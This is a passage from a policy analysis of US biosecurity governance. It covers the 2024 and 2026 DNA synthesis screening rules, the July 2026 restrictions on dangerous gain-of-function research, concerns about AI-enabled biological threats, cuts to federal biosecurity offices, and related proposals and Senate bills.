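The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) tried to change this in April 2024 with its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). The White House announcement presented screening as a targeted way to reduce the misuse of biotechnology that uses AI. According to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the preparedness office of the Department of Health and Human Services, anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from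 companies that followed the framework. Suppliers could still decline to screen, but they would lose those customers.

Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins called this a big step forward, because federally funded organizations make up about three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA. The main weakness was that suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance by signing a form.

The requirement for customers was due to begin on 26 April 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order called for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, according to a passage reproduced in Rutgers' *Federal Framework for Screening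 the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids*. It also called for enforcement, which the 2024 framework had lacked.

The 90 days ended on 3 August 2025 without a new framework. The administration was still interested in the subject, since its AI Action Plan had warned the month before that AI could help malicious people make harmful pathogens. But the replacement did not appear until 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Until then, suppliers and researchers knew that the government meant to replace the 2024 rules but did not know what the new ones would require, which probably discouraged them from spending much on compliance.

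### The November 2026 screening policy

The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening keeps the 2024 approach of regulating suppliers through their customers. Everyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". This includes subrecipients, such as a university that gets part of another university's grant.

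To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) through a screener that the government has verified. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The Department of Health and Human Services, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish a list of certified suppliers. Researchers can then check the list instead of judging a company's screening themselves.

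The biggest change, described in CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organizations, is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify screening, replacing suppliers' own declarations. NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, will write the screening standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also test screeners and suppliers by posing as a suspicious customer.

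Having NIST run these tests should make the results more trustworthy, because suppliers that grade themselves have a reason to be generous. But it also makes much of the policy depend on one agency. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, doubts that the money will arrive in time for all the work NIST has to do. His comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a report in *Science*. Endy still regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. NIST also has a head start because it had a DNA screening program before the policy came out.

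The policy is also stricter about benchtop synthesizers. The 2024 framework covered their sale, but a laboratory that bought one could then make sequences that no supplier saw. Under the new policy, a machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report any concerns they can't resolve. This could help investigators connect suspicious orders that look unremarkable to each company separately. Overly sensitive screening could also overwhelm investigators with false alarms.

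The requirements for researchers and suppliers take effect in stages over 340 days, so the policy should be fully in force around 11 October 2027. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has not yet decided how to fit the policy into its screening protocol.

Enforcement falls most directly on recipients of federal funding. The policy ties compliance to federal payments under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, so falsely certifying compliance could lead to a fraud case. Violators can also lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control purchasing centrally. A supplier that breaks the rules would presumably lose its certification and therefore its federally funded customers.

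### The case for mandatory screening, and its costs

On 3 June 2026, five months before the November policy, a broad group of scientists, executives and former officials asked Congress for a stronger measure, a law requiring DNA suppliers and manufacturers of synthesis machines to screen all orders. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces their open letter. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organized the letter. The signatories included OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

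The letter calls the evidence about AI's present effect on biosecurity "genuinely mixed", which fits the results of the laboratory trial with novices. But it argues that AI is improving fast enough to "meaningfully erode" the knowledge barrier that has held attackers back. It adds that screening was a good idea before modern AI and that people can support it whatever they think of the technology.

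This letter was easy for AI executives to sign because the law it proposes would put the burden on a different industry. That doesn't make the argument wrong. Anthropic separately proposed in June that developers of leading AI models should have to test for catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency. But screening shouldn't replace safeguards on the models themselves. Large DNA suppliers that already screen would also benefit from the law, because their competitors would have to pay for screening too.

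The cost of screening includes software, staff to review flagged orders and years of record-keeping. The Johns Hopkins center calls this cost modest, but it is probably harder for a small supplier to bear, because much of it is the same however many orders a company fills. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, as a problem policymakers must manage. Established suppliers could, for instance, favor standards that newer competitors can't afford to meet. Hopkins recommends expanding the industry of outside screening companies, which might help small suppliers by letting them buy the service rather than build it.

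Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the November policy but expects it to create a great deal of work for institutions' biosafety officers. Delayed orders can also hold up experiments, which matters most in an outbreak, when laboratories urgently need material from the pathogens that screening flags.

Even supporters of screening think it succeeds only if legitimate customers can still get genetic material cheaply and easily. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) include this among their goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. They also want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of them to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests.

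These burdens seem to be better reasons to design the system well than to reject it. Many of the largest suppliers already screen voluntarily and remain successful, so the ordinary burden of screening can't be overwhelming. But NIST needs enough money to do its part well, because poor software would flag more innocent orders and slow verification would leave researchers with fewer suppliers.

### The July 2026 policy on dangerous experiments

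The screening policy controls what researchers can buy, while the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, controls which experiments the government will fund. Both policies come from the May 2025 executive order, and the research policy replaces a 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens.

The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. To count as dangerous, the research must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, helping it spread or re-creating an extinct one. It must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. The ban also covers creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

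A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, can still receive funding after a review. The policy defines "potential" more precisely than most official warnings define "could". An experiment has the potential for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy does not give a percentage. Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count, so they do not trigger a review.

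Scientists must first assess their own proposals and confirm the result in writing. If a project falls into the second category, they and a committee at their institution prepare a risk assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous. A single national body then reviews the project, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency. The policy calls this body independent, although the funding agencies set it up and its members include government officials as well as outside experts. The body may audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists declared to be of no concern.

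The policy also bans funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern" or with listed foreign institutions and individuals. Other risky research abroad needs a check that the host institution provides adequate oversight.

The timetable is somewhat confusing because one passage gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, until 16 January 2027, while another gives funding agencies 120 days, which ended on 17 November 2026. The suspension of potentially dangerous research that Trump ordered in May 2025 continues until the guidance and the review system are in place.

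That suspension has disrupted research. Forty projects that agencies paused in 2025 remain on hold, according to a Chinese-language article, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half concern tuberculosis, a surprisingly large share of a list of the most dangerous research, since the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Officials have also halted some antibody studies.

The policy's critics include Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of risky pathogen research. He thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins says it aims to chill all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down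 ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The penalties make the concern about a chilling effect more credible. Researchers who fail to recognize and report that their work has unexpectedly become dangerous may lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Because the definition is broad and the penalty could end a career, a cautious scientist may avoid a useful experiment that the review body would have approved. But the policy explicitly allows for essential medical products and has reviewers weigh their benefits against the dangers. Clear guidance with worked examples could resolve much of the disagreement.

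### Purely computational research

The July policy does not prohibit purely computational research, such as using AI or other software "to design novel forms of biological agents", unless the research involves a listed country, institution or person. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent based on a computer design, if the work would meet the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous research.

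The policy therefore distinguishes between designing an agent and making it. This distinction is defensible because a design does no physical harm until someone makes the agent, and officials would find it much harder to inspect calculations than laboratories.

The disadvantage is that a dangerous design may itself be harmful information that others can copy and use outside the United States. The policy's definition of serious consequences includes an "information hazard", but that definition applies to research with a biological agent, so it does little about a design that exists only on a computer. The policy does not include controls on biological data or design tools, which would act earlier.

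Instead, OSTP will convene a group from several agencies to monitor developments involving both AI and biology. The policy sets no deadline for creating the group and gives it no power to stop a project. Officials must review the whole policy at least every four years. That is a long interval for this technology, given that ChatGPT had only just come out in December 2022.

### Who remains outside the rules

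The November policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It encourages suppliers to screen all orders. A supplier with both federal and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but nothing requires it to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to take on the expense.

Inglesby estimates that three-quarters of US customers are federally funded, but the policy may cover a smaller share of the risk. The amateurs and terrorists whom officials worry about are unlikely to hold federal research grants, although the trained insider in the MITRE study might well work in a funded laboratory. The policy guards against people without grants mainly if it persuades suppliers to screen everyone. Esvelt hopes that it will, and bills now before Congress would require suppliers to do so.

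The July policy covers somewhat more private research. An institution that receives any federal life sciences funding must evaluate all its life sciences research, including projects others fund, and report potentially dangerous projects each year. Institutions with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. The policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require a new law, and it leaves privately funded research to a working group.

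Older equipment is another exception. Gronvall points out that the screening policy applies to new benchtop synthesizers, but many older machines are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back the old machines but doesn't require them to.

AI developers also have no clear duties under the screening policy. The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy makes suppliers and their customers responsible, and "not necessarily" those who build biological design tools or the AI models behind them. A university team that publishes a powerful design tool would have to follow the new purchasing rules when it orders DNA, but no new rule would govern who may use the tool.

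The screening policy does not apply directly abroad. Hopkins argues that American purchasing power could still spread screening, because foreign suppliers that want US customers would have to meet US standards. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also pursuing their own measures. Supplier screening would still not cover states that make their own DNA. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic of any origin.

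## US offices responsible for biological threats

No single federal agency has ever been responsible for biosecurity. Intelligence agencies look for foreign biological weapons programs, the Department of Homeland Security tries to detect attacks, and health agencies respond to outbreaks. White House staff are supposed to coordinate them. The Trump administration closed or shrank several of the offices that did this work after it took office in January 2025, and in 2026 it began to rebuild some of that capacity.

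### The closure of ODNI's biosecurity center

The National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, which paid for the 2024 MITRE study, was the part of ODNI most directly concerned with biological threats. It began in 2005 as a center on the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and Congress added biosecurity to its name and duties in March 2022. The law reproduced in Counsel Stack's *National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center* required it to lead the "integration and mission management" of all intelligence work on biosecurity and foreign biological threats. Its director was the Director of National Intelligence's principal adviser on these subjects.

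In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganization called "ODNI 2.0" that would move the center's core functions to the National Intelligence Council and to Mission Integration, another part of ODNI. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* argued that the center was redundant because the Council already monitored intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, and that acting on global health issues was well outside ODNI's core mission. ODNI expected the move to save about $29 million a year, roughly 4 percent of the $700 million it hoped to save from the whole reorganization.

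Congress then wrote the closure into law with an act of 18 December 2025, which gave the Director 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to terminate the center. The exact closing date is unclear, but the center had probably stopped working months before the deadline. On 4 February, *American Biodefense* (Friedrichs, 2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, already referred to "the former bio unit at the ODNI". If the February report exists, it came out when the office best placed to coordinate it was closing or already closed.

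The act kept most of the center's duties and gave them to the Director of National Intelligence. Jay Clayton, who now holds that post, also runs the White House's AI portfolio. Having one official responsible for both biological intelligence and AI policy could help the government connect the two subjects, but with two such large jobs, he will depend heavily on staff who understand biology.

ODNI's argument about redundancy is stronger for analysis than for coordination. In December 2024, Congress had removed "analyzing" from the center's main intelligence duty, which left it mostly coordinating other agencies' work. The Council's analysts may well have covered the same threats, but that does not mean they also coordinated the agencies' work. Pandora Report (2025) doubted that the Council could handle coordination on the same scale. Mission Integration might be better suited to it, but ODNI's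 fact sheet gave no details of how many people would move there or who would lead them.

The newsletter also compared the $29 million saving with the $18 trillion in economic damage that a Heritage Foundation report attributed to COVID-19. On those figures, keeping the center would have paid for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 1 in 620,000. The same reasoning would justify almost any spending on biodefense, because that threshold seems so easy to meet. It is harder to tell whether the center reduced the risk more than the same people would have elsewhere in ODNI, since there is no public evidence either way.

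### ODNI's priorities in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, four days before the deadline for closing the center, ODNI publicized a different biological risk in *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), which announced declassified material on US funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries. Gabbard said ODNI wanted to identify where they were and what pathogens they held, and to end dangerous gain-of-function research. She also directed the intelligence agencies to collect more information on the laboratories.

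Pandora Report objected that the evidence was four slides, none from a finished intelligence product, and that they did not support Gabbard's allegations. It accused her of repeating Russian disinformation about laboratories in Ukraine. It also contrasted her concern about these laboratories with her closure of the center and her silence about Russia's modernization of its biological weapons program.

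The release suggests that ODNI could still direct intelligence collection on biology without the center, but ODNI's public priority was oversight of laboratories the United States had funded. The release did not mention AI, but this is only weak evidence that ODNI was neglecting AI-enabled threats, because the agencies may have had different priorities in their classified work.

### Losses at the White House and Homeland Security

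A Washington Post article from August 2026, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, gives the most detailed account of the wider losses. By the end of President Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security. They coordinated the agencies and gave senior officials scientific advice. The team shrank rapidly after Trump returned to office, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity.

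The White House relied instead on a small, changing group. According to the former officials, it included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time employee from RAND, two CIA staff members with little expertise in the field, and an Air Force doctor. The White House also removed everyone from its Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress had created to lead the response to major outbreaks, and closed a health security unit at the National Security Council. Broader reorganizations broke up parts of Homeland Security that dealt with biological threats, as they did at ODNI.

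Much of this comes from four former officials who spoke anonymously because they feared professional retaliation. Readers can't check what they saw or whether they had a grievance, but three of the four had served under both Biden and Trump, and several gave matching accounts. The White House did not address the newspaper's questions about staffing. A press release from Senator Tim Kaine's office, *Kaine & Budd Introduce Bill to Boost Safety and Security Against Biological Threats*, separately confirms that the government had reorganized biosecurity offices at Homeland Security, ODNI and the National Security Council, but it does not confirm the staff numbers. The release gives the views of a Republican senator as well as a Democrat, which makes it harder to dismiss the reorganizations as a partisan complaint.

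A White House official told the Post that the administration's commitment to AI and biological safety was "clear and ongoing" and that Biden's DNA screening policy had been inadequate despite the staff devoted to it. The second point is somewhat persuasive, since a staff of 30 does not guarantee a good policy. One former official argued that the administration had "kneecapped" its ability to make lasting policy. The White House has since published its screening policy, 15 months late, so the losses may have slowed the work but did not prevent it.

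Supporters of the administration blame its predecessor for poor preparedness. American Global Strategies (2026), the consulting firm of Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien, accused the Biden administration of underfunding and mismanaging preparedness. It also said that on his first day back in office, Trump ordered the National Security Council to strengthen biosecurity. The firm could be right about the national stockpile of medical supplies, but that would not address the complaint about lost expertise.

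Friedrichs found that the President's request for fiscal year 2026 would also cut biodefense funding by $3.4 billion, or 11 percent, from about $30.3 billion. Congress does not have to follow the request. The Council on Strategic Risks, another think tank, found that actual spending peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in Trump's first year, according to the Post.

### Signs of rebuilding

The White House revived its pandemic office in the spring of 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. An anonymous source told the Post that OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and about half a dozen agencies on biological risks. The Post's article also cites a Politico report of a new White House initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official.

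Cybersecurity officials have a prominent role because AI models' growing ability to break into computer networks first changed the administration's approach to AI safety. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* says the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting of an executive order on AI security. These officials have experience with AI developers, but biological threats require different knowledge. Software companies can often fix a security flaw with an update, whereas a new vaccine has to be tested in clinical trials and manufactured.

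Science officials at Homeland Security said new technologies were forcing them to rethink how the department detects biological agents (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*). The Pentagon is using AI to analyze possible changes to antibodies, partly to prepare for new forms of the coronavirus. These projects are useful but do not replace a team that can settle disagreements between departments or identify work that no department is doing.

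The White House had evidently not finished rebuilding its capacity by September, when the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) was still urging Trump to restore it and update the national strategies.

### Who should lead

Friedrichs and the other CSIS contributors want a White House Office of Biopreparedness within the National Security Council, with authority to bring departments' biodefense budgets into one plan. Without this authority, the office could only call meetings and would have little power over a department that wanted to spend its money on something else.

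The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense took a similar approach in May 2024, when it asked Congress to put the national security adviser in charge of biodefense, with a deputy to manage the daily work, according to Axios' *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup* (2024). The adviser has direct access to the President but also handles wars and other crises, so much would depend on the deputy.

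The Commission made that proposal while Biden's larger team was still in place, which suggests that the leadership problem predates the recent cuts. Friedrichs notes that every administration since 1996 has published a plan for biological threats, but none has fully carried one out and Congress has never fully funded one. So restoring the offices that existed in 2024 would bring back expertise but might not fix the leadership problem.

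CSIS also calls for a new ODNI unit on biological threat intelligence. The unit would monitor foreign weapons development and speed up annual assessments of the risks from advances in biotechnology, AI and computing. Creating it would go further than reopening the old center, whose main job by the end was coordination. The new unit would also be clearly responsible for producing and updating the kind of warning attributed to the February report.

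The case for this unit is good because states and trained insiders are the most plausible users of advanced biological tools, and intelligence agencies are better placed than health agencies to learn what a foreign government intends. But Friedrichs led the White House pandemic office under Biden and, in the Post's article, criticized the cuts, so his report is not an independent check on the article's account.

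### Detection, attribution and response

*Deterrence by Resilience*, the Harvard study from August 2026, assumes that prevention will sometimes fail. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that threats of retaliation work poorly against biological attacks because the government may not know who was responsible. They would instead detect outbreaks early and limit the damage, to convince attackers that they would achieve little.

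They propose a national monitoring system with legal requirements for how much of the country it covers and how quickly it detects threats. It would test wastewater and sequence the genetic material in samples instead of checking only for known pathogens, which is important because AI-designed agents might not be on any list. A dedicated trust fund would pay for the system over several years and release extra money automatically in an emergency.

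CSIS wants a similar system to replace BioWatch, which the government deployed after the 2001 anthrax attacks and last updated in 2011. Under its proposal, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would combine data from all the federal departments. The Harvard study proposes placing a biosecurity team with coordinating duties at the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent department. Both approaches make health officials central to detection, which is sensible because an attack may first look like an ordinary outbreak. Intelligence agencies would still need a way to tell health officials what to watch for.

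Attribution means determining whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and where it came from. ODNI's research agency has developed tools to find signs of genetic engineering, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want to turn them into a permanent service with a reference library. This proposal should fit Gabbard's 2025 instruction to the agency to favor practical solutions over long-term concepts. Evidence that someone engineered an agent may not identify who released it, so investigators would also need intelligence and police work. CSIS recommends strengthening these capabilities at ODNI, the FBI and other agencies.

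The Harvard study proposes a reserve of private companies that would provide laboratories, computing and manufacturing in an emergency, modeled on the arrangement under which airlines lend aircraft to the military. Major hospitals would keep clinical trial contracts ready, and the government would fund prototype vaccines for the virus families that pose the greatest risk. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense called in July for investment in many of the same areas, including AI-enabled surveillance, medical treatments and attribution.

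RAND's August report also treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, according to Axios. The theory is more convincing for a government seeking a military advantage than for a terrorist who would be satisfied with causing fear. But better detection and faster vaccines would also help in natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so they are easier to justify than measures that are useful only if AI-enabled attacks are likely. The main difficulty is cost, since a national monitoring system and a standing industrial reserve would need reliable funding even in years without an emergency.

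### Bills in Congress

Two Senate bills address parts of the problem, but neither would restore the ODNI center or the White House team. The *Engineering Biology Readiness Act* (2026), S. 4363, would renew the requirement for annual briefings to Congress on the National Biodefense Strategy. That requirement expired in March 2025, and the government last issued the strategy in 2022. The bill would also require the next biodefense threat assessment to cover the risks of engineered biology, identify gaps in the rules and recommend changes, with cost estimates. Senators Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced it on 21 April 2026.

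The analysis would have to be unclassified, although officials could add a classified annex. It could therefore give the public much of what the February warning lacks, including an explanation of the threat and recommendations for dealing with it. The bill does not mention AI, but its definition of risk covers the misuse of tools for engineering biology, which would include AI design tools.

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, S. 3952, would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST a basis in law. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the bill on 26 February with two Democrats and another Republican. Among its many other tasks, the center would examine safeguards against using AI to develop biological and chemical threats. Its standards would be voluntary, and it would rely on information that is public or that companies choose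 to provide. By contrast, the Harvard study proposes mandatory biosecurity tests before developers release high-risk models.

Neither bill appears to have become law. PolicySoup's *S. 4363 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists the first as still before the Senate's homeland security committee, and Modern Action lists the second as in committee. The Congressional Research Service still described both as proposals on 16 November. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

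The annual defense bill may offer a faster route. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would require the Pentagon to develop a framework for biosecurity risks from AI models and bar it from buying models that don't comply, according to *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026), a release from NSCEB, a congressional advisory commission on biotechnology. This could influence developers that want military contracts, but it would not apply to companies or universities that sell nothing to the Pentagon.
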